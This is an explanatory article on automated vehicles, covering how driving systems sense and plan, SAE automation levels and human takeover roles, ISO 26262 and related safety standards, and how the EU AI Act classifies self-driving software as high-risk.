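# Risk classification of autonomous vehicles: safety, adversarial sensor attacks and the case for human oversight

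## How an automated vehicle drives and who can take over

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. The term covers both a family car that holds its lane while the driver keeps watch and a taxi that crosses a city with nobody in the driver's seat. Engineers and lawmakers treat driverless operation as a high-risk use of software because an error in perception or decision-making at road speed can kill within seconds, and there is no longer a driver to correct it. Grading that risk requires knowing how the vehicle gets from an image of the road to pressure on the brakes, and which people, in the car or elsewhere, can still intervene.

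An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, with no human watching the road. Driver assistance steers, brakes or accelerates while a human supervises continuously. Everyday words such as "autonomous" and "self-driving" blur this distinction. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of most of the field's vocabulary, lists both words as deprecated.

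### One approach to a stop sign

Suppose a car with its ADS engaged is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, towards a stop sign 80 metres away. In the sensing stage, cameras deliver a stream of images, and other sensors add distances and speeds. This stage outputs only numbers: pixel values, echo times and a rough position.

Perception software turns the sensor readings into a description of the scene. A trained model labels a region of the image "stop sign" and attaches a confidence score. Other software matches that region with distance measurements and tracks the sign from frame to frame, so that the system does not lose it when a passing lorry blocks the view. It also locates the car on a stored map, which may already show a stop line at this junction. The perception stage also detects a cyclist on the side road.

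Prediction estimates what the cyclist will do next, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning chooses the car's behaviour (stop at the line, let the cyclist pass, proceed) and works out a path and a speed for every moment of the next few seconds. Control converts this plan into steering angle and brake pressure, measures how the car responds and corrects any deviation from the plan. The loop repeats many times a second, and after the car has stopped, it also determines when the car may go.

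An automated vehicle that recognises a stop sign correctly may still do so too late to stop safely. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. From 50 km/h, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes about 48 metres. If the system first recognises the sign at 30 metres, the car must brake at 3.2 m/s², which passengers will notice. At 15 metres it must brake at 6.4 m/s², which is close to the limit of the tyres' grip on a dry road and may exceed it on a wet one.

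The dynamic driving task, as SAE International defines it, includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of light arriving from each direction. It is the only one of the usual sensors that can read text and tell a red light from a green one. It does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from apparent size, movement or a comparison of two views. Low sun, darkness, fog and a dirty lens all degrade the image.

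Lidar sends out short pulses of laser light and times the echoes. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from an object 30 metres away. Many thousands of these measurements form a cloud of points that traces the shapes around the car with good precision. The points do not record colour. Fog, snow and spray scatter the pulses, and very dark surfaces return little light.

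Radar does something similar with radio waves, and it also measures relative speed, because movement shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect). At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 10 metres a second shifts the echo by about 5 kHz. Radar works well in darkness and fog, but its resolution is low, and a metal drain cover or an overhead bridge can return an echo much like that of a stopped car.

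A satellite receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites because it must solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Without correction data, the calculated position can be off by several metres, which is too inaccurate to tell one lane from the next. Tall buildings reflect the signals and tunnels block them. During these gaps, the vehicle estimates its position from motion sensors and wheel-speed counts, and the error grows until the next good satellite fix.

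The map records the lanes, stop lines, signs and speed limits found in an earlier survey. It can show where a stop sign is even if a hedge hides it from every sensor, but it goes out of date as soon as a road crew moves a lane.

Because these weaknesses differ, many designs combine several sources. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in a growing number of American cities, uses cameras, lidar and radar together with maps, whereas Tesla relies mainly on cameras. A design that combines sources also needs a way to handle disagreements between them. If the map shows a stop sign but the camera doesn't detect one, someone must have decided in advance which to trust, or trained a model that in effect makes the choice.

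### Separate modules or one learned system

The stages above describe a modular system, in which perception, prediction, planning and control are separate programs that pass defined outputs to one another. Engineers can test each program alone, and after a crash they can check the log to see whether the detector missed a sign or the planner failed to respond to a sign that had been detected. The drawbacks are that an early error affects later stages and that information is lost each time one program passes its output to the next. For example, a box labelled "cyclist" omits the glance over the shoulder that would have warned a human driver that the cyclist might turn.

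An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain of stages with one large model, trained on recorded or simulated driving, that turns sensor data into a path or control commands. The model can retain details, such as a person's glance, that separate stages might discard. But it may not produce a distinct "stop sign" finding that an engineer could inspect, and its behaviour in rare situations depends on what its training data contained. In practice, developers can combine the two approaches by training the stages jointly while keeping readable outputs between them, or by putting hand-written checks after a learned planner.

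### Levels that divide the work

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, based mainly on who watches the road and who acts when the system cannot continue.

At Levels 0, 1 and 2 the driver watches the road and handles any situation the system cannot. A Level 0 car may still brake automatically in an emergency, since a momentary intervention does not count as driving automation. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both. At Level 3 the system watches the road, but a person must take over when it signals. At Level 4 the system also handles situations in which it cannot continue, without a person taking over. Level 5 removes the remaining limits on where and when the system works. Even a Level 5 vehicle could pull over and wait during a white-out snowstorm, because the definition covers only conditions that a typically skilled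 driver could manage.

In ordinary terms, the person in the driver's seat may look away at Level 3 and may fall asleep at Level 4.

The manufacturer assigns the level to describe what it intends the feature to do, though people often misread the level as a safety score. SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify the level. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback user by definition, despite being unable to take over. A higher level can also be easier to engineer. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much more difficult task. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on a city street and at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam. Engineers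 grade danger on other scales, such as the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

These definitions may change, because the technically equivalent international text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is catalogued as "to be revised".

### Where the system may drive, and how it stops

A level of automation is not very informative without the system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle designed to drive only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has such limits. They usually reflect what the technology can do, though a company may also set them for commercial reasons.

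The domain changes over a system's life. In October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. The Bulgarian newspaper Сега reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) that a month later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, after three had entered a construction zone and another had tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

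Level 3 and 4 systems have to enforce their own limits while driving, so they must notice when they reach one. A boundary on a map is easy to detect, but other limits arrive gradually. A system that needs visible lane markings may use its map or follow the car ahead through a short faded stretch, but it must hand over control or stop if the markings do not return. Limits involving water on the road are even harder to detect. In May 2026, floodwater washed a Waymo vehicle off a road in San Antonio and the company recalled vehicles, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026); by October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

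When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle needs to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a suitable place. The UN rules of 2026 call it a "mitigated risk condition". A Level 4 vehicle with a failed computing module might switch to a spare one, leave the traffic lane and park on the shoulder. If the fault is worse, it may only be able to stop where it is. The risk is "minimal" relative to the circumstances. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is still a hazard, but a smaller one than a moving car that cannot detect its surroundings.

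A Level 3 system relies on a person to take over. It issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the user then resumes driving or brings the car to a stop. Some Level 3 systems can stop on the shoulder by themselves when there is one. They are still Level 3, because a Level 4 system must be able to stop by itself wherever it is designed to drive.

### The people who can step in

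The table lists five human roles. Individuals fill the first four, while the fifth, the fleet operator, is generally a company whose staff share the work.

| Role | What they can see | What they can change | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Levels 1 and 2) | The road, mirrors and dashboard, at all times | Everything: steering, brakes, switching the feature off | At once, without waiting for a warning |
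| Fallback user (Level 3) | The same view, but may be looking elsewhere until the system asks | Takes over all driving, or stops the car | Within seconds of a request |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and vehicle data sent over a network | Gives information, a new goal or a suggested path; the ADS still steers and brakes | After the vehicle asks and the assistant has understood the scene; too slow for an imminent crash |
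| Remote driver | Usually camera images sent over a network; sometimes the vehicle itself, from nearby | Steering, braking and acceleration | In real time, less any delay in the connection |
| Fleet operator | Position, condition and fault reports from many vehicles | Which vehicles go out, and on what routes; repairs, withdrawal, contact with emergency services | Minutes to days |

Press reports often confuse remote assistance with remote driving. In one of SAE International's examples of remote assistance, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed, but the ADS still does all the driving. A remote driver brakes and steers from a distance, which SAE International does not count as driving automation. If the connection fails, a vehicle with a remote assistant can keep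 driving or wait, but a remotely driven vehicle no longer has a driver. Delay also matters more in remote driving, because a vehicle at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres in a fifth of a second.

The names also vary between rulebooks. For example, according to the online glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, SAE International allows a fallback user to sit outside the vehicle, but the UN rules adopted in June 2026 do not.

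### What is on the road at the end of 2026

Most people who ride without a driver use a robotaxi, a driverless car they summon through an app. Fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in over two dozen major cities, according to International Energy Agency figures that CTV News reported. Baidu's Apollo Go leads in China, where WeRide is among its competitors, and Amazon's Zoox runs a limited driverless service in the United States.

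Waymo is the American leader. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. By December it operated in 15 markets, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* puts its weekly paid rides earlier in the year at more than 500,000, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. In California alone, Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

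In January, Tesla was running a few cars in Austin with no safety monitor on board, and a second Tesla followed each of them, according to press accounts quoted in Off the Kuff's *Tesla sort of removes safety monitors from its robotaxis*. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. Tesla had 42 automated vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, though registration counts do not measure how many cars carried passengers on a given day. Texas Public Radio lists Texas and Florida as the only states where Tesla serves riders.

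Most features that steer and control speed in privately owned cars are Level 2, which requires the driver to watch the road throughout. Tesla has sold one such system to car owners under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised), so the same brand can refer to a car that needs a driver's constant attention or to a taxi that has no driver.

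## How engineers grade driving hazards

Whether somebody can step in also affects how carefully engineers must build the vehicle. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for dangerous faults in road vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, engineers grade each hazard separately, using three ratings. One is the chance that a person will prevent the injury in time. If that person is no longer in the car, the grade can rise even though the machinery is the same.

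### Harm, hazard, risk and failure

Suppose a memory chip in a car's camera computer breaks and blanks out part of every image, so the car no longer detects some stop signs. The broken chip is the failure. The hazard is that the car may drive into a junction where it should have stopped, and this hazard exists even on an empty road, where nobody would be hurt. A hazardous event is the hazard combined with a situation, such as a cyclist crossing in front of the car. The cyclist's injury would be the harm, and the risk combines the probability of that injury with its severity.

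Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that ISO 26262 defines some of these terms narrowly. Harm means injury to people, not damage to property, and a hazard must come from a malfunction. Safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. Measurement alone therefore cannot establish whether a vehicle is safe under the standard, because that also requires a value judgement.

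### Three ratings and a letter

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) places the grading in the concept phase, when engineers may not yet have settled the design details. They define the system, list how its functions could go wrong, and pair each malfunction with driving situations. Then they rate every hazardous event on three scales.

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light to moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries, but people will probably survive) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where a fault would matter, according to the consultancy Kugler Maag, rather than how often the fault occurs. It runs from E0 (the situation almost never arises) to E4 (it arises very frequently). Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) through C1 (simple to control) and C2 (normally controllable)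 to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The three ratings together give either "QM" or an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines the ASIL as the level that determines which requirements and safety measures engineers must apply, with D the most stringent. QM, short for quality management, means that a company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

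Engineers can look the result up in a table or, if none of the ratings is zero, add the three numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while anything lower is QM. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) states the rule for 9, 8 and 7, and 10 is the only sum left for the top grade. The table that *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adapts from the standard is an independent check. Its entries for S1, and for S2 up to E3, cover 21 combinations, and the sums reproduce all of them. For hazards that can kill (S3), the rule gives these grades:

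| Exposure | C1: simple to control | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Adding class numbers works much like adding logarithms. If each step on a scale multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor, adding steps multiplies those factors, and a one-step change in controllability offsets an opposite one-step change in exposure.

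The grade then determines how much work follows. Engineers write a safety goal for the hazard, such as "the vehicle shall not enter a junction without stopping where a stop sign applies". The goal and the requirements derived from it take on the hazard's ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the ASIL as a degree of rigour, which affects the testing techniques and documents a project needs.

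### The missed stop sign, graded twice

The ratings in this example are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own. A car travelling at 50 km/h fails to stop at a busy junction because of the broken memory chip. The car could kill a crossing cyclist, so the severity is S3. Nearly every city trip includes busy junctions, so the exposure is E4.

An attentive driver may still prevent the crash. Suppose she realises 30 metres before the line that the car is not slowing, and needs one second to press the pedal. The car covers 14 metres in that second, so she must brake at about 6 m/s² to stop in the remaining 16. Most drivers could do this on a dry road, though some would react too late or brake too gently. C2 is therefore a reasonable rating. The sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, which makes the hazard ASIL C.

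If nobody can intervene, controllability becomes C3, the sum is 10 and the hazard is ASIL D, even though the chip, the junction and the cyclist haven't changed.

Meeting ASIL D takes more engineering work than meeting ASIL C. Under the edition of the standard then in force, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* found that graceful degradation, in which the system keeps running with reduced functions, was the only highly recommended way to handle software errors at ASIL C. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy, in which a separate channel does the same job, was also highly recommended. Developers can sometimes split a demanding requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and build each to a lower ASIL, a technique called ASIL decomposition.

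The grades in the table also depend on human control. A lethal hazard in an everyday situation gets only a B if drivers can easily control it. A company that removes the driver from a supervised system therefore cannot keep the old grades, because some of them were based on the driver being able to brake or steer.

In 2018 the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center graded a generic lane-centring system for NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, and identified five vehicle-level hazards. At Level 1, and at Level 2 with a design that keeps the driver engaged, the grades ranged from ASIL B to D. All five hazards were ASIL D at Levels 3, 4 and 5, and also at Level 2 when the design might let the driver's attention lapse. A person in the driver's seat therefore lowered the grade only if the design kept that person involved. A companion report, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic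 Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), treated the disengaged driver as a foreseeable case of misuse.

### Do other road users count?

Sources disagree about whose reactions count in the controllability rating. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition that mentions only the driver. But Protean Electric's *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) quotes the standard's requirement as covering control "by the driver or other persons potentially at risk", and Kugler Maag gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. The reading that includes other people has better support, since Protean Electric quotes the requirement that engineers must follow.

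Under this wider reading, a driverless vehicle does not automatically get C3 for every hazard. If a shuttle crosses a depot at walking pace, the people around it have time to step aside, so C2 or even C1 might be defensible. The wider reading makes little difference at the busy junction, because a cyclist with right of way has no reason to expect the car to run the sign and may have less than a second to react once it does. Counting on her reaction would also make the person most likely to die in the crash responsible for preventing it.

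### A misread sign with nothing broken

Now suppose a mechanic replaces the chip, and snow covers half of the sign. The processors work and the code runs as written, but the trained model labels the sign as an advertisement and the car drives on. The cyclist is in the same danger, but this case falls outside ISO 26262, which covers malfunctioning behaviour and excludes a system's nominal performance. Koopman and Widen point out that this exclusion assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

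That assumption fits brakes better than it fits learned perception. Engineers can specify how much pressure a brake must deliver, but they train a perception model on examples because they cannot write down everything that a stop sign may look like. The examples then largely serve as the specification, and nobody can confirm by reading them that they are complete.

Familiar software tests are also much less useful for neural networks. One common measure, branch coverage, is the percentage of a program's decision branches that the tests have executed. A typical neural network performs almost the same operations on every image, so testing it on a single photograph of a clean sign may run nearly the whole program without showing how well it recognizes signs covered in snow. Developers can follow an ASIL D process faithfully without learning what share of such signs the model misses.

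### ISO 21448 and the unknown scenario

ISO wrote a second standard for dangers of this kind, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually shortened to SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency can be a limit on performance, such as a camera model that cannot recognise a half-covered sign, or a gap in the specification, such as a failure to consider that a road worker might hold up a portable stop sign.

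An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, such as the snow, leads to dangerous behaviour. ISO also includes foreseeable misuse, such as inattention during Level 2 driving. Another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks on a vehicle's security.

SOTIF work divides driving scenarios according to whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. Applied to stop signs, the four areas look like this:

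| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clean sign in daylight, where tests confirm that the car stops | A sign half covered by snow, which tests show that the model misses |
| Unknown | An unusual signpost that nobody has tested but the car would handle | A mix of light, background and damage that nobody has anticipated and that would defeat the model |

Engineers try to shrink both unsafe areas. For a known problem, they can improve the system, restrict where it operates, or have it hand control to a person. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so that last option is either unavailable or requires a remote operator. Engineers look for unknown problems through road testing, simulation and reports from vehicles in service. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the goal is to show that the function behaves safely in known scenarios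 and that further unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) shows how to calculate the probability of dangerous behaviour in a known scenario by multiplying the probability of meeting the relevant conditions by the probability that the system then behaves dangerously. No comparable calculation exists for a scenario that nobody has thought of. In an invented example, a car meets a half-hidden stop sign with crossing traffic once every 1,000 km, and its developer will accept one dangerous run through such a junction every 10 million km. The car will meet 10,000 of these signs over that distance, so it may miss at most one in 10,000. To demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss.

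Engineers still have to account for the missing driver when they apply ISO 21448. *STEAM & MoSAFE* notes that the standard evaluates hazards using the severity, exposure and controllability classes of ISO 26262, and that controllability depends on the level of automation. ISO 21448 differs in the next step, where developers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for trained models

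ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both earlier standards to AI components. It is meant to help a developer who has found the snow problem decide what to do about the model and its data. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a document that ISO can issue before it has agreed on a full international standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so it does not change the ratings in the stop-sign example. It starts from the safety requirements that engineers have assigned to the AI component and describes how to refine, test and maintain them. For the sign detector, a refined requirement might set a minimum detection rate at 50 metres in falling snow. Engineers would then check whether the training and test data contain enough snow-covered, faded and tilted signs, and update the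 dataset as roads change.

The document also proposes a causal model that links errors in an AI component to their sources, such as missing data or a badly chosen training method. It also covers the period after the car is sold, when developers collect data from the field, reassess the risk, and retrain and revalidate the model where necessary. A retrained model needs new evidence because a change that improves recognition of snow-covered signs may worsen performance on something else.

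ISO concedes in the introduction that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk, so it concentrates on helping each project build an assurance argument for its own AI components. This flexibility is sensible for a young technology, but it relies heavily on the people who write and review the argument.

### The safety case and UL 4600

Such an argument can be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO 26262 calls for a safety case, but only to show that the developer has dealt with malfunctions. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, centers on a safety case that covers the whole vehicle and any infrastructure, services and maintenance its safety depends on.

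Part of a safety case might claim that a robotaxi stops wherever a stop sign applies in its service area. The developer would break this into smaller claims: the cameras detect visible signs, the map includes hidden ones, the car slows down if map and camera disagree, and the brakes still work after a single fault. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results, fault-injection trials or field data. A reviewer then looks for gaps. For example, the map and cameras could both miss a temporary sign that isn't on the map and is hidden by snow.

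UL 4600 assumes that no human supervises the driving, so a developer cannot rely on an alert driver to make up for a gap in safety. It suits Level 2 cars poorly because the driver's vigilance and readiness to take over are outside its scope. To prompt thorough work, UL supplies long lists of topics that a safety case should address, and it expects developers to add their own.

UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Koopman and Widen note a further weakness: the people who write the safety case also define what "safe" means in it. A well-organised safety case can still have too low a safety target, so a reviewer has to judge the target as well as the evidence.

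### Objections to the ASIL for driverless vehicles

Critics object to using the ASIL for vehicles without a driver. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew. Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work at the driverless-truck developer Torc Robotics, say the driver-based rating cannot apply directly at Levels 4 and 5 and propose two measures to supplement it.

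Shinde and colleagues call one measure transferability, which is how reliably the vehicle can pass control to its own backup and reach a safe state before a fault causes an accident. The scale runs from T0, for a seamless and fully redundant transfer, to T3, for no workable fallback. They compare the class claimed for a design with the class that tests support in a given place. A truck designed to pull onto the shoulder might count as T1 on most motorways, but if a bridge has no shoulder and the truck can only stop in its lane, the evidence there might support only T2. The developer must then qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck off such bridges. The other measure, predictability, is how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to react.

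Both would give useful evidence, though transferability is hard to fit into the ASIL calculation. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that engineers rate a hazard without considering the system's internal safety mechanisms. If a developer used a backup computer to lower the controllability rating, and then used the same computer to meet the lower ASIL, it would be counted twice. Transferability works better as evidence in the safety case, where Shinde and colleagues also suggest including claims that testing has confirmed.

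*Risk Management Core* (2023) objects to the ASIL's use of one letter to set both how much a developer must reduce a risk and how dependable the means of reducing it must be. The paper accepts that this worked for driver assistance but proposes separating the two requirements for automated driving, where engineers have less experience.

Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to calculate a vehicle's total risk, so many individually acceptable hazards could still add up to an unacceptable car. UL 4600 strongly recommends summing the risks. The definition of harm also leaves out some of the ways a driverless car can do damage. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work, some involving vehicles that had stopped to avoid a crash. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had injured a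 person, but a stopped car that delays a fire engine can endanger people in a burning building several streets away.

Defenders can fairly reply that ISO never meant the ASIL to be sufficient on its own. It still suits the failures it was designed for, such as a broken chip or a brake controller that resets, and these remain dangerous in a driverless car. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) likewise treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and supplements them with UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, which gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and 4 systems.

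Most of these documents are under review or revision. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and the third edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was a working draft in March 2026. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) gave late 2027 as the new edition's likely publication date. The current edition of ISO 21448 dates from 2022, and the British version, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is under review. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in its February 2026 catalogue entry, and a working group has drafted a replacement for the 2025 edition of ISO/TS 5083. The current edition of UL 4600, the third, dates from March 2023 and added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

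## How the law classifies self-driving systems

There are four ASILs, and two hazards in the same car can be assigned different ones. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies an AI system in a product only as high-risk or not. Self-driving software is very probably high-risk, but because the Act makes an exception for vehicles, that classification does not subject car makers to its duties on human oversight and robustness. Summaries of the Act often wrongly conclude that it does.

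### The argument for the high-risk label

For software in a car, the label depends on Article 6(1), and the argument has four premises:

1. The software is an AI system as the Act defines the term.
2. The product containing it falls under one of the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I.
3. The software is a safety component of that product, or is itself such a product.
4. The product must undergo a conformity assessment by a third party, meaning somebody other than the manufacturer.

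If all four hold, the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the last three as two conditions that must both be met, so a system that fails either one is not classified as high-risk.

The first two premises are easy to establish. A trained perception model is clearly an AI system, although the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Annex I lists the regulations on vehicle type-approval (2018/858) and general vehicle safety (2019/2144).

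In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reworded the definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A manufacturer has considerable control over the purpose test, because it writes the instructions and sales material that state the purpose, but it has much less control over what happens when the software fails.

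The Omnibus also added two paragraphs to Article 6. One exempts software used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation, performance or user assistance from being classified as a safety component. The other keeps that classification for software whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a company cannot avoid it by marketing a steering feature as a comfort feature.

For the European Commission, "failure" includes false negatives, slow responses and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions. The legal category, unlike ISO 26262, therefore covers functional insufficiencies as well as broken chips. However, the draft requires the danger to be more than a theoretical possibility.

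### Lane assistance, a driverless taxi and a route recommender

The European Commission uses lane assistance as an example, including on its help page *High-risk AI in regulated products*. A provider may intend the feature only to make driving more pleasant, so it might not qualify as a safety component based on its intended purpose. It still qualifies because a malfunction could steer the car unexpectedly and cause a collision.

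Engineers applying ISO 26262 would consider controllability, but the Commission does not in its example. The draft defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and a car that drifts towards oncoming traffic is more hazardous than one that stays in its lane, even if most drivers would correct it. On that reading, a manufacturer could not take lane assistance out of the category by arguing that any supervising driver can overpower a gentle pull on the wheel.

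The ADS of a driverless taxi passes both tests. Part of its purpose is to avoid collisions and to stop safely when it cannot continue, and the Commission lists triggering a safe stop as an example of a safety function. A failure at speed can also kill people. The result is the same whether the taxi's manufacturer wrote the software or bought it from another company, because the draft also applies Article 6(1) to add-ons, software updates and remote services.

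A route recommender usually fails both tests, because its purpose is to save time and a wrong suggestion only makes the passenger late. But if a driverless lorry relied on the recommender to avoid low bridges and had no other way of knowing their height, a wrong route could send the lorry into a bridge at speed. The recommender would then be a safety component, even though its purpose is only to suggest faster routes. The Commission applies the same reasoning to software that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency, which becomes a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

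### Whether type-approval is a third-party assessment

Safety components are high-risk only if the product they belong to needs third-party assessment. Cars go through type-approval, in which a national authority certifies a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The authority usually draws on tests by an independent technical service. The manufacturer then declares that each car it builds matches the approved type.

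The Commission's draft does not settle whether vehicle type-approval counts as third-party conformity assessment. It explains third-party assessment through eight standard procedures, called modules A to H, from the EU's general framework for products such as toys and lifts. Type-approval is not one of them. A strict reader could argue that "conformity assessment" is a technical term from that framework and does not cover type-approval.

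The better reading is that type-approval counts as outside assessment. An outside authority examines the vehicle and must approve it before anyone may sell it. The European Commission says the decisive factor is enhanced scrutiny before a product reaches the market, through third-party assessment "or equivalent mechanisms". The structure of the Act also supports this reading, because if type-approval did not count, ordinary vehicle software could hardly ever be high-risk under Article 6(1), and the articles on high-risk AI in vehicles would apply to almost nothing. The Omnibus excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, but vehicle approval covers brakes and steering.

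So lane assistance and the taxi's ADS are very probably high-risk, and an ordinary route recommender is not. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

### The exception for vehicles

Annex I has two sections, and the requirements for high-risk AI depend on which one lists the product. Section A includes lifts, toys and medical devices, and high-risk AI in those products must meet the Act's requirements. Section B includes cars, aircraft and trains. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026.

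Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in Section B products from nearly all of the Act. The European Union rewrote it in the Omnibus so that only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply. Article 6(1) classifies these systems as high-risk, and Article 60a allows member states to permit testing on real roads. Articles 102 to 109 amend other laws, including the two on vehicles, and Articles 110 to 112 cover collective lawsuits, systems already on the market and future reviews. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trial schemes, apply only once vehicle law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

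That list omits Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements that high-risk systems must normally meet, including human oversight (Article 14) and robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). It also omits the Act's duties on providers. A car maker whose driverless taxi allowed no human oversight would therefore not breach Article 14.

The Act reaches car makers indirectly, through duties on the European Commission when it writes vehicle rules. Under the Commission's *Article 107*, certain delegated acts under the type-approval regulation must take the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into account where they concern AI safety components. The Commission's *Article 109* sets the same duty for implementing acts under Article 11 of the general safety regulation, which covers automated vehicles. "Taken into account" is a weak phrase, because the Commission could consider a requirement, decide that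 existing vehicle law achieves the same end, and leave it out. The Act's fines and its separate obligations on providers would not carry over, because the duties mention only Articles 8 to 15.

There is a decent case for this arrangement, because vehicle authorities already inspect cars before sale, and a second set of rules, enforced by a second authority, could contradict the first. Regulators with years of experience approving brakes may also be better than a general AI regulator at turning the "robustness" requirement into a test for a stop-sign detector. The drawback is that the label changes very little for car makers until the Commission acts. Its main practical effect may be on testing. Article 60a permits road trials to check whether a system conforms to Articles 8 to 15, so a company may end up testing against requirements that do not yet bind it.

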